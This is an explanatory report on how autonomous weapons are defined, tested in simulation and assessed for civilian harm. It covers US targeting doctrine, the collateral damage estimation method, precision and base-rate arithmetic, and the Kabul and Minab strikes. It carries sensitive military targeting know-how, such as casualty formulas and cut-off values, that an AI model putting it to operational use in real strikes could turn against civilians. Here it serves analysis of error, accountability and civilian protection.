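# Testing Autonomous Weapons Before Fielding: Simulation, Collateral Damage and Acceptable Error

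## Weapons that select targets, and the mistakes they can make

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces test such weapons before fielding them (making them available for real operations) to learn how often they will attack something they should not, and how much they will harm civilians near valid targets. Much of this testing takes place in simulation because live trials are slow and expensive, and testers cannot put real civilians in front of a live weapon.

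It is hard to tell from public sources how many of these weapons exist. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, they are not yet in widespread development, and senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has any. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *Defining Autonomy* that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything alone from launch to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Later in the paper, they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are hard to reconcile, probably because they use different definitions of "fully" autonomous.

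On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary ordered a plan for a separate command for autonomous warfare, and a day later the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous "fires" (artillery, rockets and missiles) by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congress's audit office has surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, among them tools that identify targets automatically. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and the count doesn't measure how serious the risks were.

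### Who selects the target

The most widely quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service points out that they depend on what the operator does rather than how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire-and-forget" missile, which steers itself to its target after a pilot picks out a tank and launches. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, compares these weapons to today's precision-guided weapons (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

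An autonomous weapon does the selecting itself. Picture a drone that a commander launches with the order to strike any missile launcher of one particular model inside a ten-kilometre square of farmland. The commander has chosen a place and a type of target, but has never seen the vehicle that the drone will hit. (This drone is invented, and it will be useful again below.)

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons monitored by a person who can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can fire on incoming missiles by itself while a sailor stands by to halt it.

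Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how its target is specified. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. If the commander in the example had ordered a strike on six launchers that a scout had just reported, the drone would have been semi-autonomous. An order to strike any launcher of that model would have made it autonomous, even with the same airframe and perhaps the same software.

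People also speak of a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) or "out of the loop" (autonomous without supervision). US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz stresses, although many people believe it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change matters little because the directive still defines an operator as a person.

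Other governments have not agreed to these definitions, and no international definition exists. The American definition is itself under review. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and no new text appears to be public. Bondar and Mande want the update to cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, because they believe the choice of target is really made there. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues more modestly that the existing categories only need updating. The dispute matters for testing because the definition determines which systems are subject to the rules written for autonomous weapons.

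### One engagement, from search to impact

An attack by the hypothetical drone has six steps: search, detect, classify, decide, release and impact. Until recently, people were involved in most of them. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike still takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies differ in what such a crew checks, but the general pattern is as follows.

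During the *search*, the drone flies back and forth over its square of farmland with a camera running. A pilot would have checked the map to confirm the aircraft was still inside its assigned area, and would have known where friendly troops and villages were.

*Detecting* means noticing that something is there. Software marks a patch of the image that may contain a vehicle. The sensor operator used to do this by eye, discarding shadows, hay bales and faults in the picture.

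To *classify* an object is to label it. The software compares the patch with patterns it learned in training and gives each possible label a score, such as 0.91 for "launcher". A person would look for launch rails or a red cross on the roof, and might wait a few minutes to see who climbs out.

The next step is the *decision* whether to attack. In the simplest design, the drone attacks if the score exceeds a threshold and the vehicle is inside the permitted area. The commander who used to make this decision also considered whether the rules of engagement allowed the strike, who else was nearby, and whether this launcher was worth using a weapon on.

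At *release*, when the drone commits to its dive, a pilot would have confirmed that the aim point was still on the same vehicle and that nobody had walked into the frame. In the seconds before *impact*, a pilot with a working video link could still have steered away. Afterwards, somebody would have checked the footage to see what the weapon had hit.

Machines have long done many of the tasks involved in attacking a target. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end, but a person must select the targets. When an autonomous weapon takes over selection as well, people lose their last routine chance to notice that something looks wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the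 government's own test teams, says this shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. An autonomous drone will abort at the sight of a school bus only if someone foresaw that situation and built in a response, whereas a pilot will hesitate without being told to.

Human crews also make mistakes, and human error comes first in the directive's list of the causes of failure. In a 2018 white paper, the US government went further and argued that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That may be true for a given weapon in a given place, but it is a claim about error rates, which only tests can support.

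### Four kinds of mistake

An autonomous weapon can go wrong in four ways that matter here, and they call for different tests.

An autonomous weapon can fail to recognize a real target. For example, a drone might fly over a launcher under a camouflage net without attacking it. This error doesn't directly harm civilians, but the launcher may fire an hour later.

An autonomous weapon can misidentify a civilian, a friendly unit or a protected object as a lawful target. For example, a drone might give a grain lorry with a raised bed a target score of 0.91 and dive on it.

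A weapon can classify its target correctly and still hit the wrong place. For example, if the enemy jams its satellite navigation, or the launcher it is targeting drives off during the dive, the warhead can land on a farmhouse 80 metres away.

An autonomous weapon can also hit the right target but cause excessive harm nearby. For example, it may correctly identify and hit a launcher that is standing beside a block of flats. Militaries try to estimate such harm before a strike, and an autonomous weapon must either make some version of that estimate itself or rely on one that a person made before launch.

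The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This includes attacking a misidentified target or hitting a farmhouse that no one meant to attack. It also includes collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on a military target), but only where the damage exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A trial could therefore have no unintended engagements and still include simulated civilian deaths within the permitted limits.

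The definition also fails to cover mistakes in the order itself. Suppose a commander, acting on bad intelligence, orders a strike on a building that turns out to be a clinic, and the weapon hits it as ordered. The error was human, and read literally, the definition would still count the strike as an intended engagement. Testing the weapon will never reveal this kind of error.

A weapon that passes over a target has used no force, so the mistake is not an unintended engagement. It is still a failure, because the weapon has not performed as intended. The Department of Defense says explicitly that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and that a weapon which never fires does not meet this standard. Raising the drone's threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 will make it attack fewer grain lorries, but it will also pass over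 more launchers. Whoever chooses the threshold has to judge which mistake is worse.

### The vocabulary of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it is good enough for its intended use in the real world. Suppose the specification requires the drone to find 95 of every 100 launchers in daylight at two kilometres. If it does so on the test range, it passes verification. It may still fail validation, because the region where the army plans to use it is full of grain lorries, which the specification does not cover. The Department of Defense guidebook describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable.

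Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a different sense. Their "validation data" are examples that they hold back from training and use to tune the model, so a good score on these data does not by itself mean that a drone has passed validation as a weapon.

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and measure performance against requirements. In operational testing, representative users try the system under realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for combat. The drone's manufacturer tests first, often on separate components. Government teams then run developmental tests, where most of the verification happens. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the finished drone while other troops play an enemy with nets, decoys and jammers. These tests are the closest thing to validating the whole system in peacetime. If senior officials approve the weapon,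 it is fielded, and testing continues afterwards because a software update can change how the drone behaves.

The guidebook recommends a continuum of overlapping stages in place of the traditional "waterfall", where one stage ends before the next begins. It also recommends involving testers as early as the writing of the requirements. Otherwise, the missing lorries might go unnoticed until the operational test, and the engineers would have to collect new training data for a drone they thought they had finished.

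The guidebook also distinguishes between testing the AI and testing the whole weapon. Scoring a classifier on a set of photographs measures its performance. The army needs a measure of effectiveness, which comes from testing the whole drone on a mission, with vibration and dust on the lens. Good results on the photographs are useful early evidence, but they do not guarantee that the drone will be effective in those conditions.

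### Why one accuracy figure says little

Reports on a classifier often lead with a single number, its accuracy, which is the share of all its judgments that are correct. For a weapon this number can be badly misleading. Three others are more useful, and each has its own denominator:

- *Recall* is the share of real targets that the system selects.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that the system selects.
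- *Precision* is the share of the system's selections that are real targets.

Suppose the farmland contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers and lawful targets. The drone's software has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. (The figures are invented.) On average it selects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 launchers. It also selects 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 of the other vehicles. That makes 29.3 selections, of which 9.5 are right, so precision is about 32%. **Roughly two thirds of the vehicles it selects are the wrong ones.**

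The drone's accuracy is 98%, because it correctly classifies 9.5 of the 10 launchers and 970.2 of the 990 other vehicles, or 979.7 out of 1,000. A drone that never selected anything would be 99% accurate, because it would correctly classify all 990 non-targets.

The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of lawful targets among everything the system examines. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

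precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the table, the software stays the same and only the surroundings change.

| Lawful targets per 1,000 vehicles | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 4.5% |

Accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. The top row resembles the test sets developers often build, with about as many targets as non-targets. A drone that was right in 98% of its selections on such a set could be wrong in two thirds of them over farmland, where targets are rarer, without any fault in the software or dishonesty in the test.

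Even if the drone found every launcher, its precision would rise only to about 34%. For precision to reach 90% with the original recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

The other remedy is to raise the base rate by sending the weapon only where there is little else to hit. Users of homing missiles already do this. The Department of Defense treats some of them as semi-autonomous only because crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the ones the operator chose. The commander who draws the drone's search area does something similar, and may affect the number of wrongful attacks more than the engineers do.

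The example assumes that the software checks each vehicle only once, but a real camera records many frames a second. If the software made ten independent checks of each vehicle and one positive was enough to trigger an attack, a false-positive rate of 2% per check would become about 18% per vehicle. The true figure would be lower because successive frames resemble each other, and requiring several positives in a row would reduce it further. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it applies to each check or each vehicle.

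## How militaries estimate collateral damage before a strike

Before an air strike, American planners estimate how many civilians the weapon is likely to hurt, a process they call collateral damage estimation. A trained analyst normally does this with maps, tables and arithmetic rather than machine learning. When an autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, that selection also determines which civilians will be near the explosion.

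The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all American commands. The 2009 edition is also public. Neither is current. A Joint Chiefs training syllabus (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, and Defense Daily describes one of the editions in between as classified, so some of the details below may have changed. Analysts qualify after a five-day course with 12 hours of practical exercises, according to the syllabus.

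Other militaries have their own methods for estimating collateral damage. CICDE (2014), the doctrine centre of the French armed forces, presents the French method as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them. EEAS (2015), the European Union's diplomatic service, annexed a method to a document by its military staff. The American text is the most detailed of those publicly available.

### Five questions, five levels

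The analyst works through five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably hurt?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

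To answer these questions, the analyst goes through up to five levels of analysis, starting with the crudest and most cautious. Each level ends in a "low" or "high" estimate. If the estimate is low, the analyst can stop, and the military may attack under that level's restrictions. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level.

| Level | What the analyst checks | Usual restriction after a "low" estimate |
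|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of any conventional weapon in the US inventory? | None |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within reach of a precision-guided weapon? | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within reach of this particular warhead and fuze? | That warhead, or one with a smaller reach |
| 4 | Would the blast damage nearby buildings? | The warhead must explode underground or inside the target |
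| 5 | How many civilians would the attack hurt? | Sometimes only by day, or only by night |

Most of the method involves looking for a way to attack that doesn't require counting people. Each restriction has a drawback, because a buried warhead may fail to destroy the target and a prescribed direction of attack may take a pilot over enemy guns. Some targets always need a level 5 analysis, no matter how few buildings are nearby. These include "dual-use" facilities, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and places where the enemy is holding human shields.

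### The hazard area

The first four levels depend on a distance called the collateral effects radius. The analyst measures this radius from the aim point or from the outline of the target, and the ground inside it is the collateral hazard area. If a house or market falls within that area, the estimate is high.

The radius combines the reach of the warhead with an allowance for error, which has two parts. The delivery error is the radius of a circle around the aim point in which 90% of the weapons should land. The target location error is a similar 90% radius for the true position of the target. Analysts combine them as follows:

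total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

In an invented example, a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres. The published tables round the final radius up for safety.

The radius a military uses for a warhead's effects depends on how much risk of harm it disregards. At levels 1 to 3, the military sets the radius so that a person outside it has less than a 10% probability of a serious wound. This assumes the person is standing unprotected on open rolling terrain in a "summer-weight uniform".

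A low estimate therefore doesn't mean that nobody will get hurt. If 20 people stood just outside the line and each ran a 9% risk, on average 1.8 of them would suffer serious wounds. The estimate would still be low, and nobody would have calculated a casualty figure. (The real risk at the line is probably smaller, since the radius already allows for a fairly bad miss.)

At level 4 the criterion changes from wounds to structural damage, on the assumption that civilians are indoors and would be injured by collapsing walls and debris. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define this criterion inconsistently, once as less than 1% structural damage and once as less than a 1% *probability* of structural damage. They also concede that nobody has characterized the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although troops have observed it to be a significant hazard.

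### Counting people who may not be there

At level 5 the analyst finally counts people, mostly by measuring floor space. Each regional command keeps a table of how many people to expect per 1,000 square feet in various kinds of place, such as a school, a hospital, a slum dwelling or a stadium. The table has separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If somebody has been watching the building, the analyst uses what they saw instead. The formula for each building is

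casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors in the hazard area, and for people indoors if any part of their building lies within the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for people indoors if their building reaches only the outer half.

Suppose the block of flats beside the launcher in the previous section measures 60 by 40 feet and has three floors, for a total of 7,200 square feet. If half of it lies in the outer part of the hazard area, 3,600 square feet are affected. If the table lists 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day, the formula gives 3.6 × 4 × 0.25 = 3.6 casualties at night and 3.6 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.35 by day. The analyst rounds these up to 4 and 2.

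If the launcher is parked a little closer, so that the inner half of the radius just touches the building, the factor becomes 1.0 and the night estimate rises from 4 to 15, even if the affected floor area and the number of people inside stay the same. Such jumps result from keeping the formula simple enough to use quickly with pencil and paper.

### The casualty cut-off value

The next step depends on a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The defense secretary or the president can set it for an operation, and a regional commander may set it if they have not. An estimate at or below the cut-off counts as low. If the estimate is above the cut-off at every time of day the analyst has considered, it counts as high, and the strike needs approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated that power.

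With a cut-off of 3, the first strike on the launcher would be "day attack only", because the day estimate is 2 and the night estimate is 4.

The cut-off determines who has to approve a strike, and therefore how much scrutiny the strike gets. It doesn't cap the number of civilians a strike may kill, and a strike below it isn't automatically lawful, because the commander must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. With a cut-off of 10, a strike on a headquarters that is expected to hurt 11 people goes to Washington for approval, while a strike on a lorry that is expected to hurt 9 may not.

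During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. *USA Today* reported in April 2016 that commanders in the war against Islamic State could accept up to ten civilian casualties in certain areas.

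The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, criticized the change, arguing that without a cut-off nothing forces commanders to discuss, before a campaign begins, how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Some commanders had found the cut-off confining, and Lloyd Austin, a general who later became defense secretary, was known for giving them flexibility when it blocked a strike. Holewinski may be right that a fixed number forces an early discussion, but Rumsfeld's record suggests that it may not prevent many strikes.

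### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to portray a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". Planners use it to compare ways of attacking and to decide who must approve them. It doesn't forecast all the harm civilians will suffer.

The analyst assumes that the weapon works as designed. The estimate excludes secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off an ammunition store. It also excludes passing cars and pedestrians, unless their presence can be predicted with reasonable certainty. Tank guns and most aircraft cannon are exempt from the procedure. The Joint Chiefs also don't apply it to live-fire training, where peacetime rules allow less risk than the method does.

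The analyst also takes the target's identity as given. Somebody else is responsible for positive identification, and the analyst only confirms that they have done it. Yet according to a footnote in the same document, operational experience indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. **The method estimates the harm from attacking the right target, while most incidents come from attacking the wrong one.**

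Population data can also be wrong. In the 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 rules, an analyst without imagery from the past 90 days has to tell the commander about the extra risk. Neither rule helps if a building's label is ten years out of date, even when the imagery is recent.

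"Field" estimation is a quicker version for targets that may soon disappear. A forward observer or an aircrew makes the estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode with more room for error. It is the closest existing equivalent to what an autonomous weapon would have to do, except that a person makes the estimate and a certified analyst is somewhere in the chain of approval.

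### Kabul and Minab

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that a good estimate helps little when the target has been misidentified. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport. US forces then followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, concluded that its driver was preparing another attack, and fired a missile from a drone. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The strike killed ten civilians, as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports, and seven of them were children.

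The military generally treats weapons fired by drones like those fired by other aircraft, according to a Defense Department lawyer's letter reproduced in a court declaration (Manes, 2010). In Kabul, the missile worked and hit the car. The Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. He also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch. The crew had missed the kind of passer-by that the tables leave out, but even with a perfect count of bystanders, the military would have treated Ahmadi himself as a lawful target.

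The strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, went wrong before launch. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), relaying an investigation by Drop Site News, gives at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, while ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers killed.

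The Pentagon has not published its investigation. In mid-October 2026, senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's account.

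According to them, the site had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, and the American targeting database still listed it that way. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Planners then had to finalize more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and the cuts reduced the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, from ten people to one. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the strike.

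The officials also blamed excessive reliance on Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a check for inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target. Experts quoted by NDTV suggest automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. These might have helped here because the school operated openly.

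United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding.

No collateral damage estimate for Minab appears to be public, but the method suggests what would have gone wrong. Analysts count everyone inside a dual-use target as a civilian unless they have better intelligence, but for a purely military target they count only people in the surrounding buildings. Because the school was listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility, analysts would have had no reason to use the density table's row for schools, and the children inside would have added nothing to the estimate.

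The two cases show two ways bad information can get past the people checking it. They are not evidence that machines make worse mistakes than people do, because neither weapon was autonomous. People chose both targets, and both weapons seem to have gone where they were sent.

### Checking the estimates against the ground

Comparing the estimates with the actual results of each strike would show how accurate they are. If they were consistently too high, commanders would be forgoing strikes unnecessarily, and if they were consistently too low, strikes would be killing more civilians than anyone had approved. Defense Daily quotes this argument for recalibrating the method. It also reports the Pentagon's position that the process is rigorous and that the Pentagon routinely updates the method with data on weapons and past strikes.

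Those updates depend on accurate counts of civilian casualties. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested such counts for *The Uncounted*, published in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and witnesses, and checked with the American-led coalition which strikes were its own. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, roughly 31 times the rate of about one in 157 implied by the coalition's own figures.

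The true ratio for all of Iraq could be lower, because the reporters did not sample the whole campaign at random. They worked in and around Mosul, where the fighting was heavy and many civilians lived close to it. But the ratio would have to be much lower for the official figures to look right.

The investigation also compared counts made after strikes, so it doesn't directly measure the error in estimates made before them. But if the military doesn't record a civilian death, it can't learn from that death that its estimate was too low, and its estimation method could look accurate for years because nobody checked.

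### What software would have to do

Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, AI would start actions while people monitor, according to NDTV. If the drone from the previous section finds a launcher while out of radio contact, no analyst is available, so the software has to answer the five questions itself or work within answers that somebody gave before the drone took off.

The geometry is the easy part of the estimate because the drone carries one kind of warhead, so it needs only a few radii and a map of buildings. For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow analysts to draw the radius around the houses along a road instead of around the vehicle. The drone can then attack on the stretches of road that lie outside every circle. It has to allow for how far the target moves during the dive. A launcher driving at 15 metres per second will travel 150 metres during a 10-second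 dive.

Software can also do the level 5 arithmetic instantly, but it needs data to put into the formula. The drone's map and no-strike list are at best as recent as its launch, and they would still contain any mistake like the one at Minab. A camera may be better than the tables for spotting pedestrians, because it shows the street at the moment of attack, but it can't show who is inside the flats. If the software detects nobody, it may have missed people who are there.

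Identification is harder still. The Joint Chiefs want it done twice, once when planners develop the target and again just before the attack. A target that a drone finds on its own hasn't been through the first check. The drone could take a second look, but it would use the same camera and classifier, so whatever caused an error the first time would probably cause it again.

An analyst who gets a high estimate can suggest a smaller warhead, a different fuze or another direction of attack, or can pass the decision up the chain of command. The drone may be able to wait or approach from another side, but it can't change its warhead or refer the decision to a person. Somebody must therefore decide in advance how much expected harm is too much, and program the drone to abort above that level.

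A commander can have much of this work done before launch by ordering an estimate for the whole search area. Planners would draw the radius around every building in the ten-kilometre square and forbid attacks inside the circles. The drone would then mainly have to determine its own position, where the launcher is heading and whether anyone is standing nearby. This would protect the people in the farmhouses, but not the driver of a grain lorry that the software mistakes for a launcher, because the lorry itself would be the target.

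## How an autonomous weapon is tested in simulation

To measure how often the drone's software mistakes a grain lorry for a launcher, testers have to show it many grain lorries, most of them in a simulator.

Military testers classify simulations by what is real in them. In a *live* test, real people use real equipment in a real place, even if the warhead is a dummy. In a *virtual* simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, like a trainee pilot in a flight simulator. In a *constructive* simulation, the people are simulated as well, so it can run without an operator and as fast as the computers allow.

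Testers often mix the three. They might fly the real drone over an empty range while a computer feeds its software simulated images of launchers, lorries and villages. The Department of Defense calls this "live, virtual and constructive" testing, and advises teams to start with mostly constructive elements and add virtual and live ones as the weapon matures.

### From trillions of scenarios to one exercise

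In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense sets out an end-to-end test process for autonomous systems. It assumes that no single method can produce enough evidence, so a team has to combine several. The main tests run from the most artificial to the most realistic:

| Test | What is real | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-real-time simulation | At most the software | How does the weapon behave across very many scenarios? |
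| Processor in the loop | The software and its onboard computer | Does it decide in time? |
| Operator in the loop | The software, its computer and the operators | Do people trust it too much or too little? |
| Live, virtual and constructive test | The whole weapon, facing simulated targets or threats | Does it cope with a fast-changing situation? |
| Live developmental test | The weapon and its surroundings, on a closed range | Does it respond correctly to events the testers have planned? |
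| Operational test | The weapon, its users and other units, in a wargame or exercise | Does it work in something like combat? |

Some of the analysis needs no simulated flight. Before writing the software, engineers can put a rough model of it into a model of the mission to see whether the planned abilities would help. Once the code exists, another program can search it for inputs that would lead to an unacceptable decision.

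Testers use fast simulation early because it costs little. The Department of Defense says it can examine the software in "trillions of scenarios". If each scenario were a ten-minute flight, a trillion of them would take 19 million years in real time. To finish in a month, 10,000 processors would each have to run about 23,000 times faster than that. A simulator that renders realistic camera images for a neural network is unlikely to run that fast, so at this scale the scenarios must be very short or very crude. The drone's testers might replace the images with a table of how often the classifier makes mistakes at each distance and in each kind of light. The department also acknowledges that some decision software works properly only at normal speed. Speeding it up can make the results less realistic.

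The processor-in-the-loop test runs at normal speed, on the type of computer the weapon will carry. Suppose the classifier needs 40 milliseconds per image on an office workstation but 400 on the drone's smaller computer. A drone diving at 50 metres per second would then travel 20 metres between images instead of 2, and might not detect in time that a child has run into the road.

Operators join the tests next, using simulated controls. A commander still decides where to send an autonomous weapon and needs to know how it tends to behave to make that decision. The philosopher Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes changing the speed of the simulation to help commanders learn this. If a weapon reacts in milliseconds, they would watch it in slow motion, one decision at a time. They would speed up the simulation for an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for days,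 so that they could stay attentive and judge its behaviour before authorizing a mission.

Testers also start with one component, such as the target detector and its camera, then test all the software that builds the drone's picture of its surroundings, and finally test the complete drone. Parts that work well separately can still fail together. For example, the detector might work despite a blurred image, and the navigation software might work despite a brief loss of satellite signal, but both problems at once could cause the drone to attack outside its permitted area.

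### Why cheap runs choose the expensive ones

Testers can't both cover every situation and represent each one accurately. They can simulate huge numbers of cases only by making simplifying assumptions. Operational tests require far fewer assumptions, but they take so much time and money that the team can run only a handful.

If ten conditions affect the drone, including light, dust, jamming and the angle of approach, and each has just three settings, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A test program limited to 40 live flights would cover less than 0.1% of them, so someone has to choose which combinations to fly.

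The Department of Defense recommends using large batches of inexpensive simulation runs to choose which live flights to make. If the drone identifies almost every vehicle at noon from 500 metres, and almost none in thick fog, testers will learn very little from a live flight in either condition. Live flights are more useful in the conditions between these extremes, where the result is uncertain. For example, the software may handle a low sun well until a lorry's load casts a shadow shaped like a launch rail, which raises the lorry's score from 0.5 to 0.93. Boundary-search programs look for cases like this, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour.

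A computer can vary the simulated scenes automatically. It can change the weather and terrain, add noise to the sensor or make the control surfaces respond less well. People then don't have to invent each scene, but they still have to set the range of each variation. If the range for dust stops at a light haze, no number of runs will show how the drone copes with a dust storm.

The team also uses the live flights to check the simulated runs. If the results agree, the team can include more of the weapon's components or a wider range of conditions and repeat the cycle. If they disagree, the simulation is usually flawed, and the team should fix it before rerunning the affected cases.

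This is an efficient way to use a small budget, but the live programme can miss the same failures as the cheap simulation. Testers who have never seen the drone fail in dust have no reason to fly it in dust. Reserving a few flights for randomly chosen conditions would be a sensible precaution, though testers would still need separate evidence to judge whether the simulation is realistic enough.

### A simulation of harm to civilians

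No military appears to have published a collateral damage simulation of an autonomous weapon. Classified ones may exist, but the Department of Defense's end-to-end process has no separate step for counting simulated civilian casualties. The following is therefore a sketch of how such a simulation could work, based on the department's general advice on simulation and the manual estimation method described earlier.

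Each run begins with a *scenario generator*, a program that randomly chooses the time of day, the weather, the number of vehicles in the ten-kilometre square and the position of each. The probabilities it uses matter as much as the variety of scenes, because if it puts a launcher in every scene and only a few lorries around it, the base rate of launchers will be too high and the drone's precision will look better than it is.

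A *civilian behaviour model* then moves people around. The manual method mostly uses a fixed number of occupants per 1,000 square feet, but simulated people can drive to market, leave school at two o'clock or run towards an explosion to help. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports that the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, sorted over 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm into twelve pathways under misidentification and collateral damage. One use of AI the Center proposed was to alert forces to "transient" civilians, who may pass near a target while the crew is concentrating on it. A simulation can't reproduce that kind of incident unless its civilians can move into view.

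A *sensor model* generates the sensor data the drone would receive in this simulated world. It might produce a camera image with glare, dust and motion blur, and a satellite navigation reading that jamming has shifted by 50 metres.

The images go to the *targeting software*, ideally the exact version that will fly. The Department of Defense recommends using that version where practical, but warns that the government may have to negotiate access to it in the contract. The department also wants the government to own the simulator, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. If testers have to use a simplified model instead, the casualty figures will depend partly on their guesses about how the real software behaves.

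If the software decides to attack, a *weapon effects model* picks a random point of impact. If the misses follow a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, the 6-metre delivery error given earlier (a 90% radius) corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.8 metres along each axis. The model then assigns each person nearby a chance of injury that depends on their distance from the impact and any wall in between. Unlike the result of the manual formula, this estimate needn't jump when the launcher moves a metre closer.

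Finally, the program records what happened. Suppose that in run 4,117 it is 16:40 on a market day, with a low sun behind two lorries and no launcher in the square. The software gives one lorry a score of 0.92, the drone dives, and the explosion injures the driver and a passing cyclist. The program records one engagement, a wrong target and two injured civilians, and the generator then draws another scene.

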